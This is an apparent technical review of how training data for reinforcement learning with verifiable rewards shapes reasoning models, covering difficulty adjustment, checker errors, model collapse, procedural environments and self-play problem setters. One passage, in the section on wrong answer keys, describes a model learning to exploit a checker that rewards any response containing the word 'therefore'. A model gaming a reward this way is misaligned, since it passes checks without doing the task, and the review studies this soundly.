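A large collection can therefore contain few useful problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, attempt each one eight times. The model had mixed results on only 12.2% of them, or about 9,500, and most of the others were too easy. Which problems are useful also depends on the model and on how long its answers can be. On a harder part of the collection, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems the model never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%.

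Adjustable difficulty therefore matters more than volume. As a model improves from 50% to 95% on one level of a generator, the share of groups with no signal rises from under 1% to 66%. Generating ten times as many problems at that level would not change the share, but raising the difficulty until the model is back near 50% restores the signal in almost every group. The developer of a fixed collection can only filter it, and filtering during training requires extra rollouts. In Sha and colleagues' runs of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with no signal, the model generated 8,256 rollouts to obtain 3,840 for its updates.

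A level's average accuracy can mislead, though. If a model solves half of a level's problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%, but 66% of the groups give no signal. The formula also doesn't measure whether a problem teaches anything new.

### How checker errors weaken or reverse the signal

Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right rollout earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns f, so the expected gap between them is

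J = t − f

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Suppose the checker for the primes problem rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Then J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, which gives a standard deviation of 0.484. In a large group, the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong rollouts is 0.7/0.484 = 1.45, compared with 2.31 for a perfect checker. Right rollouts still get higher advantages on average, but the gap is more than a third smaller.

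Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where repeated updates of this kind lead. They treat the model's possible approaches to a problem as the arms of a slot machine, each with its own probability of being chosen, and divide them into right and wrong. In the simplest case, with one arm of each kind, the probability p of a right answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

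Here η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, p rises towards 1. If J is below zero, p falls towards 0, and if J is exactly zero, p has no tendency to move. Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is above zero, errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final outcome.

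They estimate that a checker with J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their formulas imply a larger increase late in training if the checker rejects right answers. With a perfect checker, the remaining error eventually shrinks as 4/(ηt)², where t now stands for time. If the checker rejects half the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the error shrinks as 1/(ηt). Reducing the error to 1% then takes about five times as many steps as with a perfect checker, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 16 times as many.

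The kind of error matters early in training too. Rad and colleagues compared two checkers with J = 0.3 on Python problems, starting from a model with 12.8% accuracy. Training raised accuracy to 16.0% with the checker that only rejected right answers, and to 14.6% with the one that only accepted wrong answers. The early part of the theory explains this result better than the late-training formulas they link it to, which favour the second checker. GRPO magnifies rare rewards, so at the starting accuracy J/σ is about 1.6 for the first checker and 0.7 for the second.

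The conclusion about rate and fate depends on several assumptions:

- The checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. It doesn't favour particular wrong answers.
- Each problem is a separate slot machine, so training on one has no effect on another.
- Updates are small, and the equation follows their average. Real groups are finite, which adds random drift.
- The model sometimes finds a right answer at the start. If p = 0, it stays there.
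- There is no KL penalty. With one, p settles at a value below 1 that depends on J, so checker errors do lower the final accuracy.

The last assumption matters in practice because many training recipes include such a penalty, and all training runs are finite. Experiments with naturally faulty checkers have also only partly supported the theory. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used incomplete unit tests and found that, as predicted, wrong programs that passed did not become more common in any of three model families, but they became rarer in only one.

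### Why a wrong answer key can do more harm than random errors

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers at random might reward 78 on one pass through the primes problem and 75 or 87 on another. Over many passes these errors partly cancel out. A wrong answer key causes the same error on every pass. If the stored answer is 78, the checker rejects both right rollouts and accepts three of the six wrong ones. J on this problem is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and every pass rewards counting 1 as a prime.

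An average over the whole dataset can hide this. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong and the checker is otherwise perfect, J is still close to 1 for the dataset, but it is zero or negative on each problem with a wrong key.

A wrong key gives a mistake a positive advantage only if it matches an answer the model sometimes produces. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish such keys from wrong keys that the model never produces. If the key for the primes problem were 1,000, an answer the model never produces, all eight rollouts would earn zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

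Yang and colleagues also drop the assumption that problems are separate. Training on correctly labelled problems can raise the probability of the right answer on a mislabelled one, because the same parameters produce both. In their analysis, the right answer gains ground early in training as long as the share of wrong keys is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much the first kind of problem helps with the second. If G_c and G_n are equal, the threshold is 50% for γ = 1 but only 9% for γ = 0.1. The result also requires the right answer to start out more likely than the wrong key. The primes example doesn't meet this condition, because the model gave the wrong key, 78, three times and the right answer, 77, twice.

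Some checkers make errors that a model can learn to exploit, and the initial error rate doesn't show whether this will happen. Suppose an otherwise accurate checker accepts every response containing the word "therefore", and 1% of correct responses and 1% of incorrect ones contain it. At first J is 0.99. But responses with the word always earn a reward, so training makes the word more common. Once it is in every response, the checker accepts everything and J is zero.

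*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) argues from arithmetic experiments that the outcome depends mainly on how common such a trigger is at the start and whether responses containing it tend to be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that nobody has yet extended the analysis of random errors to errors of this kind.

### How a checker can prevent model collapse

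In methods such as STaR and rejection sampling, a model imitates the text that passes the checker. Repeating this risks model collapse, a decline in quality when models train repeatedly on model-written text. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes two causes: rare patterns appear too seldom in the generated text, and errors reinforce themselves. Suppose a model uses an unusual method in 1% of its solutions and writes 100 solutions for the next round of training. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the method, which would leave the next model with no example of it. Mixing in real data reduces the problem, and according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), theorists have shown this for many simple kinds of model.

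Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved that a checker can also prevent collapse, even if it makes mistakes. In their setting, a model labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and is wrong with probability e. The checker keeps a share t of the right labels and a share f of the wrong ones. A new model then trains only on what is left, which consists of right and wrong labels in the proportion (1 − e)t to ef. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfect if the right labels are in the majority, which means that

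e < t / (t + f)

The new model gets everything wrong if most of its training labels are wrong. Suppose the model that produces the labels mislabels 70 of 100 examples, and the checker again has t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. The checker keeps 27 right labels and 14 wrong ones, so the new model succeeds. Without the checker, it would fail.

This condition is stricter than J > 0. If the first model mislabelled 90 of 100 examples, 9 right and 18 wrong labels would remain after checking, and the new model would fail even though J would still be 0.7. GRPO avoids this failure because it compares each rollout with the group's average, so it doesn't reinforce a wrong answer merely for being common. The threshold for imitation assumes two classes, where all wrong labels for an example are the same. It is probably too strict for open-ended problems, because wrong numerical answers often differ from one another.

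Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that predicts the eigenvalues of matrices, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first choice was accurate to within 1% only 20.2% of the time, but the best of 50 candidates was that accurate 60.4% of the time. The model could produce better answers than it could pick out, so a checker could help. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, which had trained on 200,000 real examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The results matched the theory less closely than they suggest. Filtering began to help when the threshold reached about 0.65, which they call close to the original model's error rate, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.80.

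A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. When Feng and colleagues used a Llama-3 model to select news summaries written by Llama-2, its selection was about as good as random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries. Llama-2's own selection worked better. But Llama-2 could choose from summaries of many more articles than it had originally trained on, so this is not evidence that a model can improve by judging its own answers to a fixed set of questions.

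### The checker's own bias sets the limit

Feng and colleagues analysed a single round of filtering. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds, in which a model generates data, a checker filters it and the model trains on what is left. They used linear regression, where learning means estimating a set of unknown numbers. The checker has its own estimate of those numbers and accepts only data that fits it closely enough. This makes the model's estimates less noisy but pulls them towards the checker's.

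Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 13 and the checker's is 11. If each round halves the distance to the checker, the model moves to 12, then 11.5, then 11.25. Its error falls from 3 towards 1, which is the checker's own error. A model that started at 10.5 would move away from the true value, to 10.75 and then 10.875. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the checker's value if the amount of accepted data grows without limit from round to round. A stricter checker speeds this up but doesn't change the end point. The need for growing amounts of data may matter in practice, since *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models first improved and then got worse when the amount of filtered data per round was constant.

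Yi and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, starting with a model trained on only 500 real images. After 40 rounds it scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000. However, the checker had itself been trained on all 60,000 real images, so the improvement came indirectly from real data. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a checker redirects collapse rather than eliminating it, because the model ends up imitating the checker instead of itself. When the checker is a vote among the model's own answers, imitating the checker is the same as imitating itself, since they share the same bias.

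None of these results addresses transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of task absent from the training data. In Rad and colleagues' model, nothing learned on one problem affects any other. Yang and colleagues do connect problems, but their theorem assumes that training on one helps with another and doesn't predict when it will. Feng and colleagues, like Yi and colleagues, study only how well a model learns the task that generated its data. The theory can help a developer choose N for the primes problem, but it can't predict whether practice on such sums will improve a model's geometry or legal reasoning.

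## Reinforcement learning experiments on difficulty and variety

Theory suggests that a developer should keep adjusting the difficulty as a model improves, but it doesn't show whether writing more kinds of problem is worth the effort. Several groups have tested both ideas by training copies of one model on different data and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Any difference in the results then comes from the data or from chance, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models that differ in many ways. However, most of the models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Several comparisons also appear to rest on one training run per condition, so a gap of half a point may be noise.

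### Raising the difficulty as the model improves

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, each consisting of a procedural generator and its checker. Many come from programming contests, but instead of writing a program as contestants did, the model has to work out the program's output by reasoning in text.

Training on each environment starts at level 0, the easiest. The software draws new problems from a window of levels and records the model's accuracy on the highest one. After at least 128 attempts at that level (16 rollouts on each of eight problems), it checks whether accuracy has reached 90%. If so, it adds a harder level and drops the easiest one if the window would otherwise exceed four levels. It then restarts the count. Every environment has its own window, so a model can be at level 12 in one and still at level 0 in another.

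In the sorting environment, the list has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers at level d:

| Level | Numbers to sort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 350 |
| 100 | 41,000 |

A problem is most likely to give a signal when the model solves it half the time, but a threshold of 90% still leaves a signal in most groups. With 16 rollouts, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time produces a mix of right and wrong answers in 81% of groups. Many of the environments also give partial credit, so rollouts that are all wrong can still differ in reward. For example, the sorting checker raises the share of correctly placed numbers to the tenth power, so a list of ten with two numbers swapped gets a reward of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

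To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone, comparing the moving window with three fixed ranges of difficulty. On levels 0 to 1, the model eventually mastered every problem, so the share of problems with differing rewards fell to zero and learning stopped. On levels 0 to 100, that share stayed above zero but was much lower than with the moving window, and the model did worse on both the training task and unfamiliar tasks. This is unsurprising for sorting, since half of those levels involve lists of more than 350 numbers. The range from 0 to 20 had an advantage because the test of the trained skill used the same levels, but the moving window still matched or beat it.

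A developer could find a good fixed range for a single environment by trial and error, but this is impractical for hundreds. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels but gave consistently worse results than the moving window. The comparison probably overstates the moving window's advantage, because the test problems came from levels 0 to 4 and most of the problems in the fixed range were harder. A narrower fixed range might have performed almost as well.

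Programming problems usually have no parameter that controls their difficulty, so *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) has a teacher model adjust them. The teacher, which needs no training of its own, writes a problem based on a snippet of code, reads a summary of how the student model did on it, and revises the problem over several turns. This produced many more valid problems than generating each one in a single step, and it naturally yielded series of related problems of increasing difficulty. Adding the synthetic problems to the training data consistently improved programming performance in experiments with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Further runs used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Performance on mathematics, which was not part of the training, improved in most cases.

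### When the model rarely succeeds at the start

Lowering the difficulty helps only if some level exists at which the model's reasoning works. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, examined what happens when it mostly doesn't. Their generator draws a random network of ten yes-or-no variables that influence one another, and prints all the relevant probabilities. It then asks one of three types of question:

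- **Association:** how likely is one variable to be true, given that someone has observed another?
- **Intervention:** how likely is it if someone sets the other variable by force? A low barometer reading makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down does not.
- **Counterfactual:** given what someone observed, how likely would the variable have been if another had been set differently?

A program computes the exact answer, and the checker accepts the model's probabilities only if they are within 0.01 of that answer. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,000 questions of one type and tested them on all three types. For comparison, they trained copies by supervised learning to state the answer without any working. The table gives accuracy on association questions for models trained only on intervention questions.

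| Model size | Before training, reasoning in text | After RLVR | After supervised training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16.9% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| 7 billion | 23.9% | 60.1% | 49.4% |
| 32 billion | 66.5% | 81.9% | 60.7% |

RLVR was clearly better than supervised training for the two larger models. The 32-billion-parameter model did better by reasoning with no extra training than it did after supervised training. For the smallest model, RLVR was slightly worse than supervised training. Its gain from RLVR is also less impressive than it looks, because these figures include questions on which the observation makes no measurable difference to the answer. Without those questions, the smallest model scored only 24.3% after RLVR.

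The smallest model had also largely stopped reasoning. In a sample of 80 of its answers to association questions, the share with no explicit probability calculation rose from 19% before RLVR to 83% afterwards. Lu and colleagues suggest that its step-by-step attempts were so rarely right that training favoured answering directly. This explains the result better than starting accuracy alone, since the 7-billion-parameter model began only seven points higher. The deciding factor seems to be whether the reasoning itself sometimes earns a reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning did, and the share of its sampled intervention answers with derivation errors fell from 40% to 16%.

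RLVR did not beat supervised training at any model size when models were trained and tested on counterfactual questions. A standard way to answer such questions is to build a second copy of the network for the imagined case and link it to the first. Lu and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and found no attempt to do this, before or after training. A hint in the prompt describing the method made little difference.

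The result shows that a checker and thousands of fresh problems are not enough if the model almost never reaches a right answer by sound reasoning. The supervised models in the main comparison had no worked solutions to imitate, so the result is not evidence that reinforcement learning is generally better than imitation.

### More kinds of problem or more of the same

Zeng and colleagues trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments to find out whether an endless supply of one kind of problem is enough. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that were absent from all four sets.

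Accuracy on the unseen environments rose with the number of training environments for every model, with the training procedure otherwise identical. Since even the multiplication environment can generate unlimited problems, the extra benefit must come from the additional kinds of problem. There was only one set of each size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of which ones were included. Four environments with more varied puzzles might have done much better than four that were mostly arithmetic. The unseen environments also came from the same collection as the training ones, with similar wording and many of the same contest-style ideas. For distillation, the OpenThoughts project, which builds open training data, found that a few good sources of questions worked better than many.

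Writing 400 environments by hand takes a lot of work. Zeng and colleagues tried having language models do it, but the questions were often ambiguous, and the generators and checkers were unreliable. *ReSyn* also uses a language model, but filters out the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote eight environments for each of about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" or "time scheduling". The same model then judged the code and the questions, and revised those that failed. Finally, it attempted the problems, and *ReSyn* kept an environment only if the model's accuracy fell significantly as the difficulty level rose. This removed environments that were trivial or impossible at every level. About half of the environments, 418 in total, remained after filtering.

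One of them prints a grid of numbers and asks for the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Going straight down the left side and then along the bottom gives a total of 24. Starting down to the 5 and then right to the 1 looks better at first, but every path through that 1 totals at least 25. The checker finds the 24 path with a short program, without relying on an answer from the language model.

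Training on 16,000 problems from these environments improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on all four tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of varied reasoning tasks | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a harder version | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.8% | 14.0% |

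The improvement in mathematics is notable because the training data contained no ordinary mathematics problems. The BBH gain is less clear, because some keywords came from looking at BBH tasks and the gain shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8 when each question came after three worked examples. On BBEH, always giving the most common answer for each task would have scored 13.1%, so 14.3% is still poor.

*ReSyn* also tested variety, keeping the total number of problems at about 16,000. Training on 400 environments with 40 problems each gave 75.2% on BBH, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25. These results support a benefit from very broad variety, but they don't show steady improvement as the number of environments grows. The score was higher with 25 environments than with 100, which suggests that a random choice of environments can shift the result by at least a point or two.

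In a third experiment, the language model supplied the reward by writing a checker, writing code that computed a reference answer, or working out the reference answer in text.

| Source of the reward | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| Checker written as code | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Answer computed by code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Answer reasoned out in text | 68.8% | 14.3% |

On BBH, rewards based on answers computed by code worked much better than rewards based on answers reasoned in text, presumably because the reasoned answers contained more errors. A checker had almost no advantage over code, which makes sense for problems such as the grid that a program can solve easily. A checker should matter more when a solution is easy to test but hard to compute, though the experiment doesn't isolate such problems. On BBEH, the source of the reward made almost no difference.

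### Combining environments

New kinds of problem can also come from joining existing ones. Xiang and colleagues, whose method for linking generators by matching data types appears above, used 300 environments that a language model had written. Suppose a problem starts with the numbers 41, 9 and 656, and has three operations: take the largest number, factor it into primes, and add up the factors. The results are 656, then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 41, then 49. From such a chain they make several types of problem:

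- **Sequential:** the model carries out the operations in order and reports each result. Its reward is the fraction completed before the first mistake, so getting 656 right and the factors wrong earns ⅓.
- **Sort:** the model sees the starting numbers, the final 49 and the operations in shuffled order, and has to put them in an order that works.
- **Select:** the list also contains decoys, such as "take the smallest number", and the model has to choose the right operations as well as their order.

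A fourth type, called parallel, puts several independent problems in one prompt. Xiang and colleagues compared training on these combinations with training on the same 300 environments one at a time. The scores are averages over tests of programming, mathematics, puzzles, following instructions and understanding long texts.

| Model | Before training | Single environments | Combined environments |
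|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

Combining 50 environments gave the 4-billion-parameter model a score of 50.8, slightly above the 50.4 from 300 single environments. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.2 with the combined environments and 48.8 with the single ones. Increasing the number of single environments from 50 to 300 raised the smaller model's score by only 0.2 points, a much weaker effect of variety than Zeng and colleagues found. The tests may explain the difference, since Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of variety on problems from their own collection, while these tests were unrelated to the training environments.

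Both methods used the same number of training problems and steps, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. A combined problem contains between two and twelve smaller ones and leads to longer reasoning, so the model gets more practice per problem. Combined problems are also harder, and rewards rose faster on single environments. With single environments, the smaller model's test scores soon levelled off at about 50.5, while with combined problems they kept improving. The benefit of combining problems may therefore come partly from difficulty, and a moving window over single environments might have closed some of the gap.

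With sequential problems, the average score rose from 50.8 for chains of two to 51.2 for chains of five, then fell to 50.7 for chains of six. These differences are too small to establish five as the best length. But rewards did fall and vary less as chains grew, as expected in theory when problems are too hard. The select type was so difficult for the 4-billion-parameter model that the model earned almost no reward, and Xiang and colleagues left this type out of those experiments.

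### Fresh environments against existing collections

A developer may have a choice between building new environments and continuing to train on existing problems. Zeng and colleagues took ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after extensive RLVR on about 136,000 problems, and trained it further on all 400 of their environments. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing with the old problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours.

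This is good evidence that the model could still improve and that its old training data was the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence for adjustable difficulty, because the new training also included unfamiliar problems and more varied tasks. A different team also did the continued run, so its settings may have differed in other ways.

In a second, more closely matched comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenThinker3-1.5B on either their environments or DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems, using the same settings and number of steps. The model had previously been trained by distillation, but not by reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the environments led to scores about two points higher on average. An advantage in programming and general logic is to be expected, since DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics. More surprisingly, the model trained on the environments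 also scored higher on two of the mathematics tests, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench, and about the same on AIME, although the environments were not designed to target any of these tests.

Zeng and colleagues argue that their environments were also much cheaper to build than DeepMath-103K, but their comparison leaves out the labour of writing 400 environments, which they describe as substantial.

### Where an extra unit of data helps most

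An agent, a model that acts through tools, needs a question, a checker, and something to act on, such as a code repository or a website. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured three ways of adding training data for agents. A developer can add environments, add tasks to existing environments, or have the model make more attempts at the same tasks. Environments here differ in their tools, the rules for how those tools respond, or their checkers. The 400 text environments of Zeng and colleagues count as a source of tasks in this scheme, so the results for environments don't apply to them directly.

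He and colleagues fitted the following formula to each kind of data, holding the other two fixed:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate on the test, so lower is better. D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how much of that one kind of data they add. The exponent α shows how quickly the rest shrinks. Doubling D multiplies it by 2^(−α), which is 0.75 for an exponent of 0.41. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with a Python tool, the results were:

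| What increases | Exponent α | Reducible loss removed by doubling | Reducible loss removed by a 32-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 76% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 59% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | 32% |

When He and colleagues increased the number of environments or tasks, they kept the number of rollouts and model updates the same, so the model got more variety without more practice. Extra attempts required extra computation but still helped least, and with computation held equal, the exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08. The three factors ranked in the same order in all 21 settings they tried, which included models of 4 to 14 billion parameters from three families, two training algorithms, and tasks in programming, web browsing and search. The exponents varied, so they claim only that the order is general.

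Even the order needs care, because "environment" covers two things. In the mathematics experiments, all environments used the same Python server and differed in details such as whether the tool remembered earlier calculations. In other areas, He and colleagues separated such structural variants from new "worlds", meaning different repositories, apps or websites. New worlds had an exponent of 0.44, while structural variants had 0.28, about the same as tasks. In software engineering, replacing 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

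Changing only the content did very little. When He and colleagues kept the structure the same and added only new random seeds or starting states, the exponent was 0.07, so doubling their number removed only about 5% of the reducible loss. New tasks also helped little when there were few environments. This agrees with the results for text problems, where generating endless problems of one kind was a poor substitute for adding new kinds.

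He and colleagues then replaced part of the real data with synthetic data. As the synthetic share grew, success eventually fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone:

| Synthetic data | Ratio of synthetic to real at that point | Share of real data left |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 9.4 | 10% |
| Tasks | 3.4 | 23% |
| Attempts | 1.4 | 42% |

They attribute the order to how firmly something outside the model constrains each kind of data. A synthetic environment is a program that an interpreter runs at every step. A synthetic task only has to be checkable, so it may not resemble a real one. Attempts sampled from the model reproduce the model's own tendencies. This explanation fits the theory that an outside check limits model collapse, though the experiment didn't test the explanation separately. Since the total amount of data stayed the same, a higher ratio of synthetic data also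 meant less real data. The results therefore indicate how far synthetic data can replace real data. Adding the same synthetic data without removing any real data might do less harm.

The best use of a budget also depends on prices. He and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic environment at about $4.10 and of a synthetic task at $0.18. Where structural variants and tasks have similar exponents, tasks are the better buy. New worlds are worth more, but they estimate that this advantage disappears when a world costs $40, and a repository with working tests may cost more than that. In a final test on a 14-billion-parameter model, an allocation based on the fitted formulas reached a success rate of 51.3%. Dividing the data budget equally among the three kinds gave 47.3% for the same computation, and spending nearly everything on repeated attempts gave 42.9%. With an eighth of that budget or less,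 the three strategies scored within about a percentage point of each other.

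## Experiments in which models write the training problems

New kinds of problem help more than additional problems of the same kinds, but in the experiments so far, people or a fixed language model had to supply the new kinds. A developer can also train a model to write them. One model, the setter, proposes problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. The solver learns as in ordinary RLVR. The setter also learns by reinforcement learning, but its reward depends on the solver's results and should be high for valid problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. As the solver improves, old problems stop earning the setter a reward, so it has to propose harder ones.

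### The setter's reward

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a typical reward. The solver attempts each proposed problem several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed:

setter's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The primes problem, which the solver got right twice, would earn 0.75. Trivial and impossible problems earn nothing, and a proposal that isn't a valid problem gets a penalty.

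The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problem that the solver solves at all, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. But a very hard problem often gets no right answers and no reward, so its expected reward is lower. If the solver's true success rate is p, the expected reward over n attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. With eight attempts, this is highest at a success rate of about 26%.

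### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of having models write training problems to work from 2017 and 2018 on navigation and control, in which one agent set goals for another. In 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero applied the idea to reasoning models without using any existing training problems.

In Absolute Zero, a single model both sets and solves the problems. As setter, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program adds up the primes below N, the input is 20 and the output is 77. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that produces 77. In the second case, the checker runs the program on the solver's answer, so it accepts 20, 21, 22 or 23. In a third type of task, the solver gets a description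 and some example inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples. The process started from one program that returned its input unchanged.

Absolute Zero, which trains a model on problems it writes itself, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 code model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 existing problems, scored 48.6, though it started from a different version of Qwen2.5. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, however, Absolute Zero raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on existing problems raised it to 20.5. Larger code models gained more from Absolute Zero. The average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion.

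Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a method that did not depend on running code. They start with two copies of a model. The setter writes mathematics questions, the solver attempts each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If p is the share of attempts that match this key, the setter's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. In each round, the setter trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains for 15 steps on those where between three and seven of the ten attempts matched the key.

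Three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1. With an untrained problem setter, the score was 45.0, so training the setter accounted for more than half of the gain. The first round produced 5.5 of the 6.5 points, and a fourth round lowered the score to 46.5.

### When setter and solver agree on a wrong answer

R-Zero rewards the setter for questions on which a vote is least reliable. On the primes problem, the wrong answer 78 wins the vote with three of the eight rollouts. The setter would receive a reward of 0.75 for this question. The question would also fall within the range that R-Zero keeps, so the solver would train on it with 78 as the answer key.

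Huang and colleagues had a Gemini model assess the accuracy of the answer keys. They also tried using the same model both to write the problems and to solve them.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct keys | Score, one shared model | Correct keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

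Using separate models slowed the decline but did not stop it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked more of the answer keys correct on a smaller sample, but that share also fell, from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Dropping questions on which the vote was too one-sided or too scattered also helped. Without this filter, the mathematics score after three rounds was 47.4 instead of 49.1, and the average score on general reasoning tests was 26.7 instead of 31.2.

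Wrong answer keys could explain much of the eventual decline, though Huang and colleagues doubt that they are the main reason, because their smallest model peaked when 71% of its keys were still correct. That figure seems to come from the round in which the model was still improving. In the next round, when its score first slipped, only 53% were correct. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving with 49% correct keys, so the decline doesn't begin at the same percentage for every model.

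In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the setter writes both a problem and its answer. Its reward is 1 − s if a checker accepts the pair, where s is the solver's success rate, and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike in Absolute Zero, an accepted problem that the solver never gets right earns the full reward, because the checker has already verified the answer.

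They tested this on integrals, where the setter can work backwards from the answer. Given the function −1/x, for example, it multiplied by sin(ln|x|) and differentiated the product to get this problem:

∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx

During the first 50 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 31% to 65%, while the valid ones became slightly easier. The setter then learned to make them harder. By step 200, 76% of its problems were valid, and the solver's success rate on the valid ones had fallen from 42% to 18%.

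On the hardest of three integration tests, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 28.8% to 51.0% after three rounds. Ordinary GRPO reached 38.8%, and R-Zero never exceeded 31.9%. This is good evidence that an exact checker is worth using when one exists, although Lai and colleagues did not give each method the same total computation.

For general mathematics, another language model replaced the exact checker, and the new method's advantage was much smaller. It raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 69.0%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary GRPO and 66.2% for the best round of R-Zero. The comparison with R-Zero is also biased towards the new method, because two much stronger models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, checked its problems, while R-Zero had no outside help.

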